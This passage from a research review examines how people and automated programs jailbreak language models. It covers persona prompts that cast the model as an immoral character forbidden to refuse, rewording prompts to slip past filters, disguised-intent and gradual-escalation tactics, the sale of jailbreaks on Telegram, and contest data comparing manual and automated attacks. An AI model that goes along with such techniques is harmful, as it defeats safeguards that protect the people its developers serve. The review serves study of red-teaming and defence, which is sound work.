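The average looks less impressive next to the baseline. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time without any jailbreak, because the questions covered legal opinions, financial advice and political campaigning as well as more dangerous topics. Sometimes the jailbreak prevented an answer. GPT-3.5 wrote a series of campaign emails when the researchers asked directly, but declined when they put the same request inside one of the popular personas, because writing emails was out of character. Someone who understood what the persona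 was for would probably not have used it for that request.

These success rates are out of date, and they were already dropping before the study ended. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The most effective prompts still worked 47.7% of the time. Changing 5% of the words in those prompts raised their success rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%.

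By the end of 2023, exact copies of prompts had stopped working in most cases, but slightly reworded copies of good prompts still worked very well. This supports the idea that individuals mostly adapt what others have found. It also suggests that the adapting took little skill, since a beginner or a short program could change one word in ten.

Adapting old prompts has since become a much less reliable way to get the most dangerous material. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model could still be broken. But breaking the protections against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The testers presumably would not have needed hours if a lightly edited forum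 post had been enough.

### How people build and vary personas

The personas in these prompts are a good example of adaptation because people have reused them so often. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts, many from the same sites, and two coders sorted them into categories the research team had agreed on.

| Category | Prompts | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | Asks the model to imitate another AI, or a version of itself with more privileges or opposite behaviour |
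| Role play | 141 | Gives the model a character to play or a fictional situation to act out |
| Structured response | 42 | Dictates the form of the answer, such as another language or computer code |
| Hybrid strategies | 37 | Combines several strategies |
| Disguised intent | 10 | Presents the request as research, testing or a joke |

Four in five prompts belong to the top two categories, which both rely on pretending. The researchers took the most successful prompt in the collection and changed its parts separately to find out what makes a persona effective. The prompt gave the model and the user each a character, described the model's character as immoral, told it never to refuse, and asked for detailed answers.

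Giving the model's character an ordinary name made hardly any difference. Renaming the user's character had a slightly larger effect, perhaps because the original name, Niccolo Machiavelli, suggested someone with no scruples. Removing either the character's immorality or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. A shorter version of the same statements kept much of the effect. Removing the request for detail mainly made the answers less thorough.

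This explains why so many variants of DAN differ in name but otherwise look alike. The name is the easiest part to change, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these variants performed about equally well. Posted jailbreaks are therefore less varied than their number suggests. A person can produce a working variant without knowing which parts matter, as long as they keep those parts.

It also shows a weakness in learning from a community. The researchers found which parts mattered by removing them and measuring the effect. Hobbyists who keep poor records would struggle to do this, so they can pass along useless details with useful ones. Still, details that look useless may sometimes help. A seemingly pointless rewrite could get a prompt past a developer's filter that recognises the wording of well-known jailbreaks, as rewording the ChatGPT prompts seemed to do.

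The community may be better at selecting prompts than at explaining them. Across the three models that Yu and colleagues tested, prompts in each category avoided an outright refusal only 20% to 29% of the time, even though the team counted vague and useless answers as successes. In Shen's tests, the widely shared prompts achieved 68.5% on GPT-3.5. Some of the gap arises because the studies used different questions and models, including GPT-4, which is harder to jailbreak. Another likely reason is that the 68.5% covers only prompts from groups that had already become popular, while Yu's averages cover prompts regardless of how widely they had spread.

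### What people invent without examples

Yu and colleagues also came close to testing what people can do without the community. They studied four groups of 23 people, made up of novices and experts working with or without ChatGPT's help. They told all participants what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as many times as they liked, but had to start a new conversation for each query and could not talk to one another. They could use other people's ideas only if they already knew them or, in two of the groups, if ChatGPT supplied them.

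Most novices started with no idea what to do. Thirty-nine of the 46 entered the forbidden request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and it failed every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. The experts mostly skipped these approaches, so part of what they knew was which ones weren't worth trying.

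Most of what the experts tried was borrowed, and 41 of them imitated existing jailbreaks. The paper reports this as 95.3%, which implies a total of 43, but the study enrolled 46 experts. Out of 46, the share would be 89%, still a large majority.

The researchers scored responses from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. Experts' best attempts were more likely to score 2 or 3, while some novices never scored above 0. Experts also had higher total scores, which the researchers take as a sign that they could succeed in several different ways. But total scores also rise with the number of attempts, which was unlimited. The paper doesn't report the share of novices who succeeded, only that participants "often succeeded" regardless of expertise.

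This fits the community view, but the novices' best ideas fit it less well. Some of those who disguised their intentions claimed to need the answer to keep somebody safe, a version the researchers had not seen in the online prompts. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed response. Disguised intent of any kind made up only 10 of the 448 prompts in the online collection.

The forums may have neglected it because such prompts look unimpressive. The ten in the collection averaged about 40 words, while the ones that simulated another AI averaged about 360. People don't need to look up a short excuse, and posting one earns little admiration. So the shared collection probably over-represents elaborate tricks and leaves out simple ones that people can think of on their own. The result also comes from one task on one old model, and misinformation was among the easier things to get from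 models at the time.

A few participants also got the community's ideas indirectly, by asking ChatGPT for excuses or fictional scenarios instead of a complete jailbreak. It suggested several that people were already using online, which it had presumably learned from similar text. Overall, participants with ChatGPT's help did not do significantly better than those without it, but with 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

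After the experiment, participants suggested two further strategies: offering the model a choice between the real request and a much worse one, and moving gradually from a harmless request to the harmful one. Neither worked well when the researchers tried it. But some of the hobbyists in Inie and colleagues' interviews used a version of the gradual approach, so perhaps its success depends on how someone carries it out. If so, hearing about a technique is not enough to use it well, which would support the craft view. This is only a possibility, because the researchers describe their test as limited.

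They also built a program to improve the participants' failed attempts. It started with sentences from existing jailbreaks and had one language model rewrite the prompt while another rated the answers. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones. The other 37, mostly bare requests of a sentence or two, still failed after 100 rounds. The program's success rate can't be compared with the participants', because the program had many tries at each prompt, while each failed prompt was a single attempt by a person. But the experiment shows that a program can also use a community's ideas once somebody has written them down.

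### Whether jailbreakers have reached a ceiling

If most people adapt existing ideas, their attacks might stop getting more sophisticated once they run out of ideas to adapt. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that something like this has happened. They combined six public datasets, for a total of 2,224,629 conversations between people and language models. Most of the conversations came from ordinary users. The rest included conversations from two years of red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and from a site where people shared their most interesting ChatGPT conversations.

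The researchers used software that scores how toxic (rude, hateful or otherwise offensive) a message is. If both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, they counted the conversation as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's did, they counted it as unsuccessful. They classed everything else as normal. This gave 36,288 successes, 73,941 failures and more than 2.1 million normal conversations, from which they took a balanced sample of 103,981.

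They then compared the users' messages on twelve measures of complexity. Some were simple, such as the number of words and how easy the text was to read. Others included:

- *vocabulary*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words;
- *compression*, or how much shorter a standard algorithm can make the text, since repetitive text shrinks more;
- *predictability*, or how well a small language model can guess each next word;
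- *cognitive load*, estimated from how many people and things the reader has to keep in mind.

With so many messages, almost any difference would be statistically significant, however small. The researchers therefore relied on a measure of size called Cliff's delta. For two groups of messages *X* and *Y*, it is

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*),

which is the chance that a random message from *X* scores higher than one from *Y*, minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that every message in *X* outscores every message in *Y*. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

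Differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. The largest was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Ignoring ties, a random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. The complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time in the one dataset that covered a long enough period. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates.

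Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at about the level of ordinary conversation, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thinking. They think developers can expect to get ahead, at least against everyday users, rather than face an endless arms race.

The measurements don't support such a strong conclusion, mainly because of how the researchers identified jailbreaks. Someone who politely asks for dangerous information, or wraps the request in an innocent-looking story, would count as a normal user, while someone who swears at a chatbot and gets a refusal would count as a failed jailbreaker. The researchers deliberately defined jailbreaks by their outcome, because intentions are hard to measure in other people's conversations. As a result, they mostly compared offensive messages with inoffensive ones. Shen's team instead let the users decide what counted as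 a jailbreak, and found that jailbreak prompts were about one and a half times as long as other prompts.

The researchers also took the lack of a power law as a sign that complexity has a limit. Under a power law, a few attempts would be enormously more complex than the typical one, but they found no power law in any of the 36 combinations of measure and conversation type. However, many other distributions also have no upper limit. In the lognormal distribution, one of the alternatives they tested against, extreme values become rare quickly, but there is no maximum.

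People may also write simple messages because they work, and nobody has a reason to write something more complicated once the model has answered. In that case the data would show how little effort jailbreaking took, but not how ingenious people could be if they had to. The rising times in Davies' talk suggest that skilled attackers put in more effort when a target requires it.

A message's complexity is a poor guide to the quality of the idea behind it. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by phrasing requests as poetry. The verse may be elaborate, but the idea fits into one short sentence that anyone can understand and repeat. The novices who claimed they needed help keeping someone safe wrote in plain English.

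A more recent and clearer example is an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a comment that the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests", meaning they asked for help finding and fixing security flaws, as defenders do every day. If that account is right, nobody could have used a measure of complexity to distinguish the jailbreak from ordinary work, and some people would deny that it was a jailbreak.

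Creo and colleagues still worry that researchers or other advanced attackers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks and that ordinary people would then copy them, so they warn academics to be careful about what they publish. This is a version of the community view, because most people can use a jailbreak they could not have invented once someone else has invented and shared it.

### The communities in 2026

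People now have reasons to share jailbreaks less widely. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, described what looked like a coordinated crackdown in December 2025. It reported that Reddit had acted against jailbreaking on the grounds that it interfered with the operation of services, X had banned it in its terms, GitHub was removing collections of prompts, and users were moving to Discord. Whether or not the platforms coordinated, public forums where anyone could find a jailbreak in 2023 have become less dependable, and more of the discussion happens in places that outsiders can't search.

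Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, studied where these people had gone. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios said in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that jailbreaking has gone from a niche interest to an "ecosystem" in which people use each platform for a different purpose. They discover techniques on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app. Aliapoulios added that people use X to advertise and find links to the other sites, though he called this his impression and not a finding from the data.

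This community differs from the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed, who shared ideas for fun and gave each other credit. A seller on Telegram has a strong incentive to keep the method secret until someone pays. Open Measures was looking for threats, so it was likely to find more criminals than hobbyists. IT Brew also notes that the two are hard to tell apart, because breaking a company's rules for using its model can be legal.

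The sellers react quickly to new models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, someone posted about Fable 5's release on a dark web forum the next day, and people were soon discussing alleged jailbreaks of the new models. Others were offering jailbreaks for older Claude models on Telegram. ZeroFox sells information about such threats, and these offers don't prove that the jailbreaks work. Discussion of a model the day after its release mainly shows that people are paying attention.

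Hobbyists have their own reason for secrecy. The Indian Express reports that some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole. Sharing a jailbreak widely helps more people but makes the developer more likely to notice it. The Discord users who asked one another not to repost their prompts in 2023 already faced this trade-off. As working jailbreaks take longer to find, discoverers have more to lose by sharing them.

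If jailbreakers hoard their best techniques in small private groups, people gain only a modest advantage from reading public posts and a large one from knowing the right people. Hoarding also makes the community view harder to test, because the prompts researchers can collect from public posts will tend to be the older ones, the weaker ones, and those their authors didn't mind losing.

Some people who find a jailbreak would rather report it to the developer than post it or hide it, but reporting is often difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, yet researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Software companies have had procedures for reporting security flaws for decades. Without similar procedures for jailbreaks, people are more likely to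 keep a useful one to themselves, share it with friends or sell it.

Copied prompts may also be losing importance. Bitsight, another security company, describes a shift from copy-and-paste jailbreaks and private channels towards ready-made jailbreaking tools and attacks on AI agents (models that can take actions such as running code). Someone with a good enough tool would not need to find or even read the right prompt.

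## The view that jailbreaking is search, and that machines search better

On the search view, people jailbreak models mostly by trying things until something works, and what they call intuition is a memory of what worked before. A program can do the same thing faster, for as long as someone pays for it, and keep a complete record of what it has tried. If this is right, software should be able to get past a model's defences on its own, which it must do for ready-made jailbreaking tools to be useful.

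Contest logs give the search view some support, because nearly every attempt in them fails. On Crucible, about 2% of messages succeeded. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to extract secrets from protected models, in which 4% of 137,063 conversations succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%, against newer models that included the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. These rates are low partly because the puzzles were hard and players were inexperienced, but they still suggest that players don't usually know in advance what will work.

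Much of what players type is also repetitive. The conversations that Debenedetti and colleagues collected had only 6,402 different openings, counting the first 20 characters, so many teams probably varied a template. Scripts, which the contest allowed, may have produced some of this variation. Two of the three winning teams similarly tried a general attack on every target, then wrote special versions for the targets that resisted it.

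This suggests that people search, but not that machines search better. The main evidence that machines do comes from Mulla and colleagues' study of Crucible.

### How the study separated people from programs

Crucible players could type into a chat page or connect their own program, and the site supplied sample Python code. Players had to extract secrets in some of the 30 challenges. In others, they had to make the model produce an exact phrase or misuse a database or command line it could operate. The targets were mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, both from 2023.

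The researchers divided the log into 19,823 sessions, each a run of messages from one user to one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. The rules about the number and speed of messages were enough to classify 7,603 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 themselves. For the rest, the classifier used features such as the regularity of the timing and the number of IP addresses, and passed suspicious sessions to Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. The researchers counted these sessions as automated if either model labelled them that way.

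The final count was 868 automated sessions, 4.4% of the total. The labels are rough. Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, so their labels differed on at least 300. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4o flagged more sessions than the final 868.

To compare success rates, the researchers grouped together each user's sessions on the same challenge. Of the 6,627 resulting user-challenge pairs, 347 involved some automation. The paper gives the share of users who automated as both 5.2% and "3-5%", but 5.2% is the share of pairs.

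| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid (automated and manual sessions) | 187 | 63.1% |

### Which challenges favoured automation

Users who automated their attacks had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Mulla and colleagues say that automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. They also report that automation raised the success rate by 37 percentage points for techniques usually associated with human creativity, which doesn't fit this division well.

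The results for individual challenges don't fit this view either. In both librarian and popcorn, the player has to get protected data out of a database by talking to a model. On librarian, 41% of manual users succeeded, compared with 25% of those who automated. On popcorn, half of those who automated succeeded, but none of the manual users did. Only about four people automated their attacks on librarian and about four attacked popcorn by hand, so either result could easily be luck. For many challenges, the numbers are too small to show which approach works better.

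The paper gives an example of each approach. In a session on popcorn, a program sent 614 messages, changing the database code and the ordinary wording around it, and only the last one succeeded. The researchers think a person would have abandoned this attack after a few dozen failures. In the other example, a player recast a request for a secret as a guessing game and got the answer after 12 messages. The researchers credit human intuition, but the player's first 11 messages failed, so this was also a short search.

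### What the solving times show

Manual users who succeeded took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for users who automated. The paper describes this as 5.2 times as fast, although the ratio of these medians is nearly eight. Each time runs from the user's first message to the successful one, including any breaks.

These times don't show that people are faster than programs at the same task. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes, so the automated times come disproportionately from harder puzzles. The classification rules widen the gap, because any session with ten or fewer messages counted as manual. A program that succeeded on its fifth message would normally have been recorded as a quick human success.

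Averages can also rank the two methods in the opposite order from medians. On whatistheflag4, one of a series of challenges to extract a secret, the researchers report 3.9 minutes for manual users and 25.8 minutes with automation. These are presumably medians, because their list of average times gives 321 hours for manual users and 0.6 hours with automation. A few people who came back to the puzzle weeks later could account for the high manual average. The comparison for another challenge, popcorn, looks like an error. The researchers write that it took 82 minutes with automation and 167 minutes manually, but their list of results has no manual solutions to it.

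### Whether automation causes the higher success rate

Players chose whether to automate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people may have written programs for the easier challenges. The published results allow a rough check. If manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as the users who automated, with the same success rate on each challenge as before, they would have solved about 48%. They actually solved 47.6%, so the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap.

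Skill could explain much more of the difference. Writing an attack program takes some programming ability, and people who have it may also know more about how models work. The researchers didn't control for this. They also didn't report how well users who automated their attacks did on the challenges they attacked by hand, which would have been a partial check.

Another contest shows how much the user can matter. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 people the same AI assistant for a 24-hour university contest in general computer security, not jailbreaking. Participants with more experience of using AI for such contests succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for less experienced participants. The Crucible users who automated might therefore have outperformed the others even without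 their programs.

The users who automated also made many more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. The first average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the remaining attempts average about 72 per automated session.

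If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 72 attempts would do so 77% of the time. This is only a rough guide because many users had several sessions, but the number of attempts could produce a gap as large as the one on Crucible even if the programs' prompts were no better than the people's.

The Crucible data suggest that people with programs solve more puzzles, but they don't show that programs pick better things to try. A supporter of the search view could fairly reply that programs are meant to make more attempts, and the number of attempts matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model will resist jailbreaks. But that reply narrows the claim to how much programs try, rather than how well they choose.

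What a program tries does seem to matter. In Tang's contest, some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant a whole puzzle without adding any guidance. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found that with the same number of queries, an attacker model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made separate attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. The search view is therefore strongest as a claim about search that uses feedback rather than repetition.

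### Who designs the search

A person decided what each program on Crucible should vary and when to stop it. Contest players have long used software this way. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) explains that people tolerated earlier tools because the player still found the weakness, picked the tool and put the steps together. Agents built on language models automate that reasoning too, leaving the player to check the output.

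Dreadnode's *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 Crucible challenges, giving them the same description and sample code that human players receive. The models could write and run Python programs. They had ten attempts at most of the challenges, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The most successful model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 at least once.

None of the 12 models solved popcorn, though people using automation had. This suggests that software could carry out the attack, but that a person still had to design it at that time. The models also failed on librarian and three other language-model challenges that human players had solved. But three models each solved a challenge called turtle once in ten tries, while only 4 of the 69 people who attempted it succeeded.

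Dawson and colleagues emphasise that the models finished in minutes while people took hours or days. The human times include sleep and anything else people did between attempts, so the real difference is smaller. The models' successful runs averaged 19 messages and their failed runs 186, close to the limit. The models usually solved a puzzle early or not at all, so letting the same model run longer might not have helped much.

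These models are more than a year old, and newer ones could probably solve some of the challenges they failed. People are also doing less of the work in practice. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test with Dreadnode's software in which an operator stated the objectives and reviewed the results, while an agent chose and ran 674 attacks in about three hours. This is a company's account of its own product, and it shows that the agent was fast but not that it found more than a skilled person would have.

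### Combining people and programs

Mulla and colleagues recommend that a person look for a promising line of attack and then have a program work through the variations, but their results don't show that this works best. Users who combined manual and automated attacks solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated.

That doesn't show that people hinder automated attacks either. Someone who solves a challenge by hand has no reason to write a program afterwards. Many of the hybrid users probably turned to automation because their manual attempts had failed, so they were working on challenges they personally found hard. The study can't separate the effect of combining the two methods from the reasons people had for combining them.

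The researchers ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the same 17 puzzles as the human teams in Tang's contest. The best combination scored 4,900 points without help, which would have put it second. Its developers then gave it brief guidance on the five puzzles it had failed. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won.

In one of these puzzles, the agent used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person with relevant experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking more widely at the code. The agent did the rest of the work. This example shows a person recognising a dead end, but the comparison with the human teams isn't entirely fair, because the developers already knew which puzzles needed help and the agent got extra attempts at them.

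People were less helpful during the contest. Before it started, most said they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. Participants typically ran its suggested commands within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. A person helps only when they know something the program doesn't, such as which approach won't work.

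People can also supply ideas before the search begins. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a contest in which 839 people tried to hijack an AI email assistant. The researchers had a language model sort successful attacks into 12 families, then used these to guide a program that wrote 500 new prompts. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. These success rates are low, but producing the prompts took little further human effort.

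In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 75% of the time with a library of attacks that people had devised, 78% with attacks that software had proposed, and 82% with both. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 86%.) The differences are small, but adding the human-devised attacks to the software's apparently helped.

Automated search may be less thorough than it looks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed attackers that adapted over repeated rounds. By the twelfth round, their prompts had lost 37% to 39% of their variety, measured by how much the texts differed in meaning, and more of them used hypothetical framing. Yet the attackers succeeded more often than they had at the start. Changes in prompt length explained part of the lost variety, and the experiment had no comparison group to show what caused the rest. But an attacker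 that concentrates on what already works can succeed more often while leaving other weaknesses unexplored.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) makes the related criticism that automated attackers struggle to produce varied attacks, though it adds that manual red-teaming takes a lot of labour. It draws on a public game in which more than a million people have tried to get past a model's defences. Some researchers are trying to get the benefits of both approaches by letting people edit what software writes. For *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 professional red-teamers tried a system that generates attack prompts from the point of view of different personas, which they could write or refine themselves.

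### How far the result extends

Crucible's puzzles suit a program unusually well because the site checks answers automatically. In the session that solved the popcorn puzzle, the model's final reply contained a refusal followed by the secret. A program that searches replies for the secret would find it there, though a person skimming the refusals might miss it.

In an open conversation, it may be much harder to tell whether an attack has worked. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says that automation is useful when an exercise has clear boundaries, but that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. At one public red-teaming event, human judges spent a whole weekend assessing participants' reports. A program can still search, but errors in its scores will lead it to pursue the wrong attacks.

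No log study from 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between manual and automated users. Researchers have mostly used newer logs for other questions. *What Victims Take Away* (2026), for example, examines whether people who receive an attack later use it on someone else. The gap of 22 percentage points therefore rests on an analysis of one platform, with old target models, by a company that makes automated attack software.

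An experiment that gives people and programs the same targets avoids at least one of these problems, because the players no longer choose their group. OpenAI has made this comparison for prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues report that their trained attacker found more working attacks than human red-teamers had in the same scenarios.

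## What people learn from failed attempts, and how long they persist

Most attempts to jailbreak a model fail, so attackers spend much of their time reading replies they did not want. If they could learn nothing from these replies, each new attempt would be no more likely to succeed than the last, and a program could simply make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues' attacker model did better when it could revise its attack after each reply, which suggests that failures contain useful information, at least for a program. People also have to interpret the refusal, decide whether to press on or start again, and keep going when they are tempted to give up.

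### What attackers read into a reply

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed could not see inside the models they attacked, so they inferred what was happening from the output. One participant wrote prompts as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who could not ask him any questions. He treated a wrong result as a misunderstanding, so he listed the problems and worked backwards from each one to find clearer wording.

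Another participant thought that models attach to a context, and that each context has its own priorities. On this theory, a refusal would mean that the model had recognised a situation in which it was supposed to refuse, so the attacker should try to change the situation rather than the wording. The two men could therefore have drawn different conclusions from the same refusal, and the interviews do not show whose were right more often.

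Some attackers ask the model to comment on its own output. One participant would tell a model what he had wanted, point out how the answer differed, and ask what he should have requested instead. Another asked what the model would say without its restriction. Asking can be a reasonable way to get ideas, but the answers are weak evidence about why an attempt failed. A model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so they may be plausible but wrong. If a separate filter blocked the request, the model may have no information about the refusal.

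Attackers can test such theories more carefully on a copy of the model whose instructions they wrote themselves. One participant did this with a model he had told to keep an answer secret. He thought that knowing a model's system prompt was in some sense like knowing its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

Changing one instruction at a time on such a copy is close to a controlled experiment, but the copy may differ from the real target. A commercial chatbot can have filters and hidden instructions that the attacker does not know how to reproduce, so an attack that works on the copy might fail on the chatbot, and the attacker could not find out why by testing the copy.

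Random variation makes all of these inferences harder. One participant said that people who regenerate an answer many times disagree about what the results mean. Someone who gets 12 toxic answers out of 100 may conclude that the model is "12% toxic". For an attacker, the same count would mean that the prompt takes about eight tries on average to work, so someone who tried it only once would probably fail and might abandon a prompt that works.

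### How much a reason is worth

A refusal that includes a reason can help an attacker narrow down its cause. Suppose an attacker can think of eight equally likely causes, such as a particular word, the topic, the stated purpose, or a filter on the answer. If the model gives the same stock refusal for all eight, the attacker learns only that the attempt failed. If the model gives a reason that rules out six, two remain.

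Information theory measures this reduction as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities before the reply divided by the number after it. Here the reduction is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. A reply that identified the cause would provide log₂(8/1) = 3 bits.

These bits can save attempts. An attacker who tests remedies for the eight causes one at a time, in random order, needs an average of 4.5 attempts to reach the right one. With two causes left, the average falls to 1.5. Three fewer attempts make little difference to a program that can send hundreds of messages, but more to a person who writes each message by hand and may soon lose interest.

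A partial refusal can help an attacker even when the model gives no reason for it. If the model answers three parts of a request and declines the fourth, the attacker learns roughly what it will and won't answer. A one-sentence refusal of the whole request gives the attacker less information.

The example makes reasons look more useful than they often are. It assumes that the reason is true and that the attacker had no idea which cause was most likely. An experienced attacker who already suspected the right cause would learn less from the same reply. The example also assumes, unrealistically, that the right remedy always works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that many successful attacks failed when the contest organisers reran them on the same models. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where players' attacks held up comparatively well, the paper reports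 only that the success rate on the second run was at least 50%.

Suppose the attacker has narrowed the cause down to two equally likely possibilities and tests a remedy for one of them. If the right remedy works only half the time, one failure lowers the probability of that cause from one half to one third, and a second lowers it to one fifth. Attackers will therefore often drop a correct theory if they give up on it after one failure, but they will waste time on wrong theories if they never give up.

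### What honest users lose without explanations

Explaining a refusal helps honest users in the same way it helps attackers. A reason would have helped the writer in Grosse and Ebert's survey decide whether to tone down the gory scene, and the person with the innocent question clear up the misunderstanding. Without a reason, both have to guess at a wording the model will accept, which is more or less what jailbreakers do.

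A developer could try to write refusals that help honest users without giving attackers much useful information. For example, a refusal could describe what the model can help with instead of what triggered the refusal. An honest user would then know how to continue, while an attacker would still have several possible causes to test. But an offer of milder help also shows an attacker where the boundary is.

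Developers can also make a model harder to attack by making it evasive, but it then becomes somewhat less useful to everyone else. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to attack four kinds of model that Anthropic had built. The workers had the most trouble with a system that generated 16 answers each time and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The researchers had the impression that this system tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, they had also trained the scoring model to predict helpfulness.

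Some hobbyists expected the same problem. One of Inie's participants worried that better protections would lead to more "anodyne waffly answers". Another said models had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition", meaning their answers were too bland to sound natural.

The evasive system might have resisted attacks because its vague answers gave the workers little to learn from, or because most of the harmful answers were among the 14 it discarded. Ganguli and colleagues did not try to separate these effects.

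The interviews and contests also do not show whether attackers learn more from refusals that give reasons than from bare refusals. Inie's participants, Yu's participants and the contest players all saw the target's replies, but nobody compared attackers who received reasons with attackers who did not. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two groups the same model, removing the reasons from the refusals that one group sees, and comparing how many people succeed and how many attempts they need.

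Feffer and colleagues ran a related experiment on the instructions that attackers receive before they start. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones, so more information did not always help. But the attackers were language models, and the researchers varied the organiser's instructions, not the target's refusals. The two bits in the example are the most a person could learn from that reply, and it is not known how much of that information people use.

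### Escalating and starting afresh

When a request goes too far, an attacker can go back to a smaller one and work up. One of Inie's participants wanted a plan for turning all matter on Earth into paper clips, a scenario from a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal. He started by asking how to get more paper clips, got ordinary business advice, and gradually increased the quantity.

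People who start with permitted requests and move toward a forbidden one are searching for the point where the model starts refusing. Each answer shows that this point is further on, and the first refusal places it between the last two requests. Someone who starts with the forbidden request learns only that the model refuses it.

Escalation can also change how the model behaves, because the model continues from text that includes its own earlier replies. This can help the attacker, which is the idea behind the foot-in-the-door technique, but it can also work against them. Ganguli and colleagues print two conversations in which the model helped at first and then became reluctant or refused as the requests became more harmful. One of Inie's participants had a similar problem when a model added werewolves to a story. He said he could not get back to what he had been doing and had to undo his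 messages until the werewolves were gone.

Starting a new chat is a more thorough way to undo a conversation. Unless the product keeps a memory between chats, the model has no record of the earlier attempts, so they can't make it more likely to refuse the next one. The attacker can still use what they learned from those attempts, which is a considerable advantage for anyone who persists, and for automated attackers too.

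Attackers therefore have to judge whether the conversation so far is helping. Starting a new one discards whatever has made the model more likely to refuse, but also any progress they have made. NVIDIA's description of red-teamers who sense a coming refusal and back off suggests that some people judge this well, but most of the large datasets can't be used to test it. Yu's participants had to start a new conversation for every query. The players in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* could plant their text only once per attempt, so all their learning happened between attempts. Anthropic's crowdworkers could hold longer conversations, but most of their conversations had between one and four turns.

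How worrying a long escalation is depends on what the model produces. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who goads a model for twenty turns to get an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. But a model that reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still dangerous, because nobody knows how many turns the next attacker will need.

### How long people keep going

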